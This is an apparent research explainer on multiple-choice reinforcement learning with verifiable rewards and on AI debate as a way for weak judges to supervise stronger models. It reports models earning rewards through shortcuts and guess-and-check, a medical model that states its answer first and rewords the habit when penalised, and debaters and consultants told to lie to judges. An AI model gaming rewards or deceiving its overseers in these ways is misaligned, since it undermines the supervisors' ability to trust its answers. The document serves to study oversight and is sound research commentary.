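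Guo and colleagues did not estimate λ or s, but they measured how often spurious rewards occur. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the reasoning in sampled answers, and people checked its judgements. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. If only n had changed, random guessing would account for about three-quarters of the spurious rewards in the two-option case under the formula. The true share is probably lower, since extra distractors also reduce s. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, better distractors cut the rate from 26% to 11%.

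### Training with one weak or one strong distractor

To see whether distractor strength affects what a model learns, Guo and colleagues trained two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, on 8,004 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. In some runs they kept only one distractor per question. They measured strength by having a model answer each question eight times and counting how often it chose each wrong option. For the scores below, they used the model being trained to identify the strongest and weakest distractors, and tested it on 1,413 other questions, all with ten options.

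| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Using the weakest distractor lowered scores substantially, especially for Qwen2. There is much less evidence that choosing the strongest one helps. It beat a random distractor by 0.8 points on Llama and 0.3 on Qwen2, but with 1,413 questions, the sampling error for a score near 50% is about 2.6 points either way. When DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the strongest distractor instead, both models did slightly worse than with a random one. Guo and colleagues conclude that a distractor works best if the model being trained is likely to pick it. That is plausible, but these differences are too small to establish it.

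Weak distractors can also leave the model with nothing to learn from a question. If all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. With the weakest distractors, the share of questions the models answered correctly on every attempt rose quickly, and the models' written answers became shorter.

### Training and testing with different numbers of options

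Even after its best two-option run, Llama scored more than five points lower than it did after ten-option training. Part of that gap comes from the number of options in the test. When Guo and colleagues tested the same models on two-option questions, two-option training produced the higher scores. Llama scored 80.3% after two-option training (with random distractors) and 77.0% after ten-option training, and Qwen2 scored 77.6% and 68.7%. Across runs with two, four, six, eight and ten options, models generally did best when the test had about as many options as their training questions. Training with too few options usually lowered scores more than training with too many.

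A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, followed the same pattern. Two-option training raised its two-option score from 81.9% to 86.1%, but its ten-option score only from 62.6% to 62.9%. Ten-option training raised the two-option score to 83.8% and the ten-option score to 67.9%.

Some of the lost accuracy on ten-option tests may come from a bias toward certain letters and have little to do with how well the models reason. Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the letters A to J and counted how often the models chose each letter. After two-option training, both small models chose A and B too often, which makes sense because no other letter had earned a reward. After ten-option training, their choices were close to even.

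Adding more wrong options partly fixes the mismatch. Each model wrote eight extra distractors for each two-option question and then trained on the expanded set. Llama's ten-option score rose from 52.4% to 56.1%, and Qwen2's rose from 46.7% to 50.7%, slightly above its score after training on the original ten options. Distractors written by much larger models worked about equally well, so the gains probably did not come just from a stronger model's knowledge.

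Fewer spurious rewards did not reliably produce a more accurate model, which fits poorly with the theory. Averaged over all five test formats, Qwen2 scored 58.9% after two-option training and 58.8% after ten-option training, even though spurious rewards were two and a half times as common with two options as with ten in a sample pooled from both models. Llama did better with more than two options, but hardly improved beyond four.

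Accuracy after training can be a poor guide to the quality of the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) use "spurious" more broadly, for rewards with little, no or even negative relation to the correct answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. They traced the gain from random rewards to clipping, a step in the training algorithm that limits each update. Clipping can amplify a model's existing habits, such as working through a problem in computer code, which this model did more often after training. Spurious rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

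Leaked test questions may also explain such gains, and Guo and colleagues chose Qwen2 over Qwen2.5 because of this concern. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) proposes a model in which random rewards can help even without leaked questions. Experiments that reward picking the right option therefore need to include several model families and, ideally, check the reasoning as well as the score.

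### What better distractors add

Guo and colleagues then tried to improve the distractors in MedQA without changing the number of options. Another model generates new wrong options, and the procedure keeps those that the model being trained picks. Once that model has picked every distractor in a question at least once, the procedure tries to replace the weakest with a stronger one. It runs for seven rounds and adds less than a tenth to the total computing time.

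A plausible distractor can also be a correct answer. In a check of 5,000 questions, 652 proposed distractors meant the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". The procedure rejects distractors only when they mean exactly the same thing as the correct answer, so a different treatment that a doctor would find equally acceptable could pass. The reward would then penalise sound reasoning.

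The researchers compared this procedure with three ways of turning the questions into short-answer ones. The scores are averages over five medical benchmarks.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No RLVR training | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
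| Questions rewritten as short-answer | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Improved distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The headline gains of 3.2 points for Qwen2 and 3.3 for Llama compare the trained models with the same models before training. Training with the improved distractors raised scores by 1.7 and about 2.5 points, respectively, over training with the original options. Guo and colleagues also report averages over three runs, but these do not establish the size of that second gain. The scores listed there for training with the original options nearly match the untrained models' scores in the main results (39.33% against 39.39% for Qwen2), which suggests a labelling error. In separate tests with Qwen2.5-14B, the improved distractors raised scores over the original options by 2.7 points on law questions and about one point on the medical benchmarks.

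### Whether to keep the options

Several developers have decided against training on multiple-choice questions. For its reasoning model, ByteDance converted them into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions "to eliminate the possibility of guessing" and to assess reasoning better (*Seed1.5-Thinking*, 2025). According to Guo and colleagues, Moonshot AI's developers also avoided the format for their reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, because they thought it harmed training.

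Converting a question can change its meaning, and marking then depends on answer matching, which can produce errors. ByteDance's matching model was right on 82.7% of 456 cases chosen because it handled them unreliably. A version trained to reason before giving its verdict was right on 99.3%, but needed far more computing power.

In *Med-RLVR*, an experiment at Microsoft Research, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the answer options in the prompt while training Qwen2.5-3B on MedQA questions. The model received a reward of 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted answer. Partway through training, it began to open its reasoning with a statement such as "The correct answer is C" and justify the choice afterwards. The researchers had not seen this problem reported for mathematics or programming, and suggest that listing the candidate answers in the prompt may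 be the cause. When they penalised the behaviour, the model still gave the answer early, but in different words.

The model still scored about eight points higher on health questions from MMLU-Pro than one trained by ordinary imitation of the correct answers. That comparison gives RLVR an advantage, because the imitation-trained model had learned to answer without reasoning. The test was also multiple choice, so it can't show whether the improvement would carry over to a doctor's open question.

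Guo and colleagues argue that removing the options discards useful information. An expert-written distractor often represents a specific misconception, and a model that chooses it is penalized for that mistake. In a free-form format, the model encounters only the mistakes it makes itself.

Their results support a narrower claim. Improved distractors beat every form of conversion on average, by 1.7 points on Qwen2 and 1.0 on Llama. All three conversions beat the original distractors by at least a point on Llama, while the differences on Qwen2 were negligible. Four of the five benchmarks were multiple choice, which favours training with options, as the researchers' own work on mismatched formats would predict. They classify the fifth, PubMedQA, as a short-answer test, though its answers are only "yes", "no" or "maybe". On that benchmark, the improved distractors did best for Qwen2 and worst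 for Llama. Settling the disagreement for free-form work would require training models both ways and grading the answers and reasoning they produce without options.

### Guess-and-check without options

Removing the options amounts to making n very large in the formula. The term λ/n almost vanishes, but (1 − λ)s may not, because a model can still reach the right answer by searching, remembering or trying likely values. A reward for the final answer is the same whichever way the model reached it.

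Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning in 3,528 free-form solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One problem asks for the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. A model presented a formula as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. The answer was right, but the solution didn't show that the formula held beyond those three cases.

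A panel of language models judged whether each solution had replaced the step under test with this kind of shortcut. Among answers marked correct, the share that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Across all solutions, shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of those to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions.

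The figures depend on a debatable idea of what counts as a shortcut. In another example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested odd numbers nearby until a run of six primes gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so matching the product proves the answer is correct, which is enough for someone who only wants the primes.

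The panel also made mistakes. On 300 solutions labelled by experts, it found 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds, but with those error rates the panel would overcount wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions really used a shortcut. False alarms may be rarer in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the expert sample. The low rate on textbook problems also suggests this.

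In a further experiment that did not rely on the panel alone, the researchers told three models to derive their answers rigorously or admit that they could not. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the correct answers that were lost were apparently ones the models could not derive.

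Ren and colleagues suspect that RLVR encourages this behaviour, since a model can earn a reward by guessing and checking but not by giving up. They studied finished models, so this remains a conjecture. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) similarly reports that many models trained mainly on final answers drift towards trying out branches and revising them. In Ren and colleagues' tests, newer GPT and Gemini versions used fewer shortcuts than older ones, though Claude Opus 4.8 used more than Opus 4.7, so later training has not made the behaviour steadily worse.

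Ren and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that in questions without options, whole numbers and named items are easier to guess and check than formulas. When ByteDance's team removed the options from its training questions, it also changed some mathematics problems so that their answers would be whole numbers. This makes the answers easier to mark, and may also make them easier to find by search.

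In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model to check solutions to free-form mathematics problems that had reached the correct answer, and found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of them across three models. While Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on such problems, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed near 30%. Giving flawed solutions the same negative reward as wrong answers slowed early progress but led to better results later. Ding and colleagues infer that flawed solutions help a model that cannot yet solve a problem properly, and hold it back once it can.

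Ding and colleagues' remedy is a second model that inspects the reasoning behind correct answers, but this model can also guess during training. If it only has to say whether a solution contains an error, it can often be right without finding one. They therefore also made it identify the step with the first error, and reduced its reward according to how far off it was.

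## Debates between two given answers

Training a second model to find errors, as Ding and colleagues did, resembles debate, an earlier method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, and that training reward the copy that wins.

In the game Irving and colleagues propose, two debaters see a question and each states an answer of its own choosing. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, about where to go on holiday, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of many possible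 lines of argument, but if both debaters argue as well as they can, it should lead to the point that decides the question. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

Debates also show why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and Bob disputes her count. Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Bob wins, the judge learns that Alice's count is wrong, but not what the right count is.

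In this game, both debaters may be wrong. They may also give the same answer, or argue that the question cannot be settled. Later experiments mostly used a narrower version, in which the researchers choose two answers, one of them correct, and assign one to each debater. Irving and colleagues also did this in their own test. They reasoned that if the honest side beats every liar, a model trained to win would learn to be honest.

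### One debate about a short story

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a reading test built mainly on science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, with four options per question. Researchers reduced each question to the correct option and one wrong one. The debaters can read the story and quote from it, while the judge sees little or none of it.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a full debate about the main concern of an alien ship. One answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the other is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The side arguing for the masters quotes the ship begging a passenger not to hurt himself, because its masters would be displeased. The other side argues that masters who want their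 captives intact are probably bounty hunters, and quotes a line comparing the passengers to rabbits in a snare. The first side replies by quoting the ship's statement that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The judges could also look at the story for a few minutes, but someone without it could follow the debate.

The two options settle most of the question before the debate starts. In both, the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, so the debate only has to establish who the masters are. The line about questioning and examining counts against the bounty hunters, which leaves the other option. If the judge had the question without the options, the same line would not show whether the ship cares most about its passengers, its own survival or something that neither side had mentioned.

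With two given answers, one debater always defends the correct one, so catching a debater in a falsehood can settle the question. Suppose a judge who considers both answers equally likely catches one debater saying something false, and dishonest debaters are caught this way nine times as often as honest ones. The judge should then give the opponent's answer a probability of 9/10. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, catching Alice in a falsehood rules out only one of infinitely many numbers.

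### More than two options, or no right one

Ruling out one wrong option quickly becomes less useful as options are added. A judge who knows only that one option is wrong will pick the right answer every time with two options, a third of the time with four, and a ninth of the time with ten. If both options in a two-way debate are wrong, there is no honest debater, and the judge has to choose a wrong answer even if each side refutes the other perfectly.

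A test by Irving and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, gives some evidence about how the number of options affects judging. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

| How the judge decided | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
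|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, ten possible digits | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, ten possible digits | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, only the two claimed digits | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The main result is the rise from the top row to the bottom row. About half of that rise with six pixels, and more than two-thirds with four, appeared only when the judge compared two digits instead of ten. Irving and colleagues attribute this to commitment, since a liar who has named a digit can't switch to another halfway through. In the ten-digit version, any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar. The two versions therefore differ in both how free the liar is and how many digits the judge chooses between, and the test cannot separate the two effects. It also lacks a baseline in which the judge sees random pixels and chooses between two digits.

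This test was harder for the honest side than the later ones in one respect. The liar won an image if any of the nine wrong digits could win, so the honest side had to beat all of them. In the reading experiments, the liar had to defend only one wrong answer, which someone else had chosen. Each question in those experiments was designed to include one correct option, so they don't directly test what happens when both answers are wrong.

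### From no gain to a large one

The first debate experiments on QuALITY found that arguments did not help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers each argued for one option per question and selected supporting passages. Then 194 crowd workers judged, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Roughly half of the questions had a distractor that met both of the researchers' criteria for plausibility. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw the selected passages, and 71.7% when they saw both the passages and the arguments.

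The experiment also suggests how much easier the reading test is with two options. The researchers chose some distractors because at least three out of five hurried readers had picked them when given all four options, so at most 40% of those readers were right. With two options, a little more time and no arguments, the new judges got 70.2% of these questions right. Some of the rise is due to the extra time, and questions chosen because five people did badly on them will tend to look easier with new readers. A better chance of guessing correctly and fewer options to search for probably explain much of the rest, although Parrish and colleagues do not find their own explanation fully convincing.

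Parrish and colleagues suspected that arguments would help more if each side answered the other. In their two-turn experiment, they added counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes per verdict and let them abstain. After reading the counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Judges with only the story and the passages were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant.

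In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Judges saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted, but they could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has to defend one of the two answers, chosen at random. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, where the rater cannot tell a true answer from one that is only plausible.

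Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, or 0.68 and 0.48 after correcting for chance. The study had no group that answered without help, but in 91% of debates judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they started out close to guessing. The comparison with consultancy is less secure because the researchers added consultancy partway through and the mix of participants changed.

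When GPT-4 took the experts' place, judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. They did better when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's clumsy lies revealed which side it had been assigned. With only two options, a judge who detects the lie can choose the other answer without understanding it, whereas on an open question the judge would know only that the consultant was unreliable.

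Judges usually ruled against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer, because debaters defending the correct answer could misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, believing it would help. Some questions also had no clearly right option. After each debate, the debaters rated the answer that QuALITY marks as correct. They called it wholly ambiguous 10% of the time and probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time. Judges earned points for choosing the marked answer, so debates on these questions became arguments about what the question's author had in mind. People who ask an AI system their own questions don't have to guess what another author meant.

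In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models do all the arguing and measured how well judges answered without the story or any help.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two options only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

These are the strongest results in favour of debate from this period. The model judge could not tell which answer was right from the question and options alone, so its whole gain came from the debaters. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%. With selection for more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

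Much of the gain seems to depend on the quotations. A software tool checked each quotation against the story and marked exact matches as verified. Model judges did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. Models also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this problem by using the most plausible wrong answer to each question, which made the dishonest side stronger.

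### Judges who can see everything the debaters see

Hiding a document is a convenient way to make the judge weaker than the debaters, but a more capable AI system may differ from its supervisor in reasoning as well as in access to information. Kenton and colleagues therefore hid an article from the judge in only three of their nine tasks. In the other six, five with text and one with images, the judge had the same information as the debaters, whose only possible advantage was greater capability. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models served as judges.

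Only five of the tasks used randomly drawn distractors. QuALITY kept the plausible distractors that Khan and colleagues had used, and BoolQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, already had yes-or-no answers. For school mathematics problems, the options were two computer programs, one of which produced a wrong result. For logic puzzles, the options were a correct chain of reasoning and a copy with "is" and "is not" swapped. A random distractor may be easy to rule out, which would raise the judge's unaided score and leave less room for debate to improve it, but would also weaken the dishonest debater's case.

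Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but the results were more mixed when debate was compared with a judge that answered directly from the question and the two options.

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
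| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even where debate helped, judges did better when they could read the article themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only model that could judge the image task, did not do significantly better or worse with debate than when answering alone.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. On the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, only one result from these two models favours debate. If debate made no difference, four independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. The researchers suggest that models may be poor at judging debates because developers train and select them for answering questions directly.

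The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Pointing out a false claim only settles a question if the judge can recognise that the claim is false. Six of the 12 errors on TruthfulQA involved ambiguous questions, where the dishonest debater chose a reading that favoured its answer, so the format arguably didn't guarantee that only one option was right.

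### How assigned sides lower the baseline

A consultant that has to defend a randomly chosen answer is wrong half the time, however much it knows. This builds a low baseline into the experiment. If the consultant defends the right answer in a share q of the sessions, the judge's accuracy is

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b

where a is the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right, and b is its accuracy when the consultant is wrong. A judge who believes everything has a = 1 and b = 0, and so scores exactly q. That is 50% when sides are assigned at random. If the consultant picks its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the same judge scores 80%.

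For example, human consultants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues fooled judges 40% of the time when they defended the wrong answer, so b is 0.60. They defended the right answer half the time and overall accuracy was 74%, so a must be about 0.88. These judges scored 24 points more than a gullible judge would have. Suppose the consultants had instead chosen their own answers and been right 80% of the time, with a and b unchanged. The judges would have been just as good at seeing through a consultant who defended the wrong answer, but they would have scored about 82%, only two points more than a gullible judge.

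Beating consultancy is a modest achievement for debate, because a debate judge always hears the case for the right answer, while a judge in consultancy with assigned sides hears it half the time. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline and say that an advantage over the judge answering directly would be much stronger evidence.

### Letting the model choose its side

Kenton and colleagues also studied two arrangements closer to how people would use such a system. In open consultancy, an idea they credit to Fabien Roger, the consultant defends the answer it believes. In open debate, a protagonist defends the answer it believes and an antagonist defends the other. For both, the researchers reused the transcripts with assigned sides, keeping only those in which the assignment matched the answer the model gave when asked directly.

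The model's own choice was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of image questions, so a judge that always agreed with it would have got the same scores. In open consultancy, judges came close to always agreeing, and the consultant convinced them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

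Overall accuracy does not show this tradeoff. Suppose that, compared with open consultancy, debate lowers the judge's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the protagonist is right and raises it by 30 when the protagonist is wrong. Debate then gives higher overall accuracy only if the protagonist is right less than 75% of the time. On tasks with a hidden article, where the model was right most often, open consultancy produced higher overall accuracy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did worse with debate. Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate in training, where the greatest danger is a judge that rewards a model's mistakes.

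That advantage depends partly on having two options, because the antagonist had the correct answer to defend whenever the protagonist was wrong. If the model had written its own answer to an open question, an opponent with a different answer might also have been wrong. The researchers suggest testing a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may agree, as in the original proposal.

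### Whether judge accuracy is the right measure

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare methods of supervision. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always accepts it. On a sample of school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore have a judge accuracy above 90%, and could beat every method that relied on a weak judge's own scrutiny, even though it involves no supervision.

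They propose to measure how much better a model does by telling the truth. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

p_true is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after a model has argued for that. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference ln p_true − ln p_false is zero and the model gains nothing from honesty. If a judge gives an honest model's answer 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

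In a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater is being assessed, so p_false is 1 − p_true. If the judge gives the correct answer 0.8, it gives the wrong one 0.2, and the difference between their natural logarithms is about 1.39. For this kind of debate, the new measure only re-expresses the judge's score. The objection therefore weakens the debate results less than it weakens comparisons with consultancy, which depend on how often the consultant happens to be right.

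In a small trial on 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini judged arguments from models that could use a calculator. Debate had the highest agent score difference. Consultancy did worse than a judge working alone, perhaps because questioning the consultant left the judge more open to manipulation. As in the earlier studies, the dishonest models were following instructions to lie, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might be better at it.

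Accuracy is still useful to people who rely on the verdicts, since it measures how many are right while models behave as they do now. The proposed measure also keeps the two-answer format, because it needs one true answer and one false one. An open question has countless false answers, and a model trained to win would look for the most convincing of them. The digit experiment came closer to this by letting the liar try all nine wrong digits.

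### What later experiments changed

All these studies prompted existing models, or people, to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train models on the judge's verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained its debaters but kept the two-option version of QuALITY. The judge's instructions stated that each question "has a single correct answer".

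The models in the early experiments were also much weaker than current ones, so GPT-4's clumsy lies reveal little about how well a dishonest debater could argue today. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for two assigned statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with no hidden document. About half of the judges were led to start with a false belief about the general topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no gain. Because the 507 participants were spread over five experiments, the sampling error on such a figure is about ten points either way. Judges therefore corrected their initial errors, but their final accuracy was not clearly better than chance.

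Model judges in the same study gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The researchers also required each debater to stick to one general position, because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise end up expressing the same view in different words. The instructions therefore partly created the disagreement that the judge was supposed to resolve.

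*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) drops both the given answers and the assigned sides. One copy of a model writes its own solution to a mathematics problem, another criticises it, and a weaker model decides whether the final answer is correct. Training rewards both copies according to that verdict. The judge no longer has a second answer to choose if it rejects the first.

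## Debates over an answer the model wrote itself

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model writes a computer program or solves a logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. Both copies then argue their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model from the same family labels the solution correct or incorrect.

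The 976 programming problems came from CodeContests+, a set of competition tasks. The 120 puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule behind example grids and applies it to a new one.

This setup removes much of the help judges had in earlier debates. The critic has no answer of its own, so the judge can't find the right answer by eliminating a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues had already let one debater choose its side, but the other still had to oppose it. Here the critic may agree, and both copies of the model may be wrong. The balance of correct and incorrect answers also depends on the model that writes them. The strong models solved between 60.5% and 73.7% of the tasks on their own.

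The judge still gives one of two verdicts, though, and the tasks still have an answer key. Software runs each program on test cases, or compares the finished grid with a hidden correct one. The need for a key ruled out a lot of material. The researchers dropped several datasets because the labels were often wrong or the models already solved nearly everything. On BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the debates exposed tests that did not match the written instructions, so a program could follow the instructions and still fail.

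### Results for five pairs of models

The main comparison is with open consultancy, in which the writer defends its solution without a critic. In a simpler baseline, the judge sees only the problem and the solution.

Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, which treats "correct" and "incorrect" as two labels and asks how well the judge uses each of them. For one label,

F1 = 2 × (times the judge used the label rightly) / (times the judge used it + times it applied)

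Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer label counts as much as the more common one. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Writer and critic | Judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
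| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three rows and made no significant difference in the last two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the consultancy score rose while the debate score barely moved. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as more reliable. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those two gains could also be too large.

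Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. F1 for the label "incorrect" rose by 21 to 25 points in the three successful pairings, while F1 for "correct" rose by 4 to 7. A writer's defence of its own solution makes the judge more likely to approve it, whether or not it is correct. The critic gives the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

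Later rounds of argument rarely changed the judge's verdict. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, it gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases in these three pairings.

### Whether debate only made judges less biased

Macro-F1 has no fixed chance baseline. If a share π of the solutions is correct, and a judge approves a share q at random, its expected scores are

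F1 for "correct" = 2πq / (π + q)

F1 for "incorrect" = 2(1 − π)(1 − q) / [(1 − π) + (1 − q)]

A method of supervision can raise macro-F1 just by making the judge less inclined to approve. On balanced data (π = 0.5), a judge that flips a coin gets an F1 of 0.50 on both correct and incorrect solutions, so its macro-F1 is 0.50. A judge that says "correct" at random 90% of the time gets 0.64 on correct solutions and 0.17 on incorrect ones, an average of about 0.40. A judge that approves everything gets a macro-F1 of 0.33. All three are right half the time, and none can tell a good solution from a bad one.

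In an online discussion with the researchers, a reader of the paper objected that consultancy pushes judges towards approval, so it would look worse than debate on macro-F1 even if neither method gave the judge any useful information. Earlier debate experiments could use plain accuracy because their format made each side right half the time.

The researchers replied that accuracy would make consultancy look better than it is once most solutions are correct. A judge that always agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378. They also estimated the effect of bias for the larger Qwen pair. The judge approved 86.4% of solutions in consultancy and 79.0% in debate. Judges approving those shares at random would have scored 0.487 and 0.498, a difference of about one point, compared with a measured gain of 14 points.

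They then reported the changes in accuracy and in balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions with its accuracy on incorrect ones. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on balanced accuracy, no matter how often it approves.

| Change from consultancy to debate, in points | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 | +14.0 |
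| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |

The same three pairings improve on every measure, so the choice of macro-F1 did not create the result.

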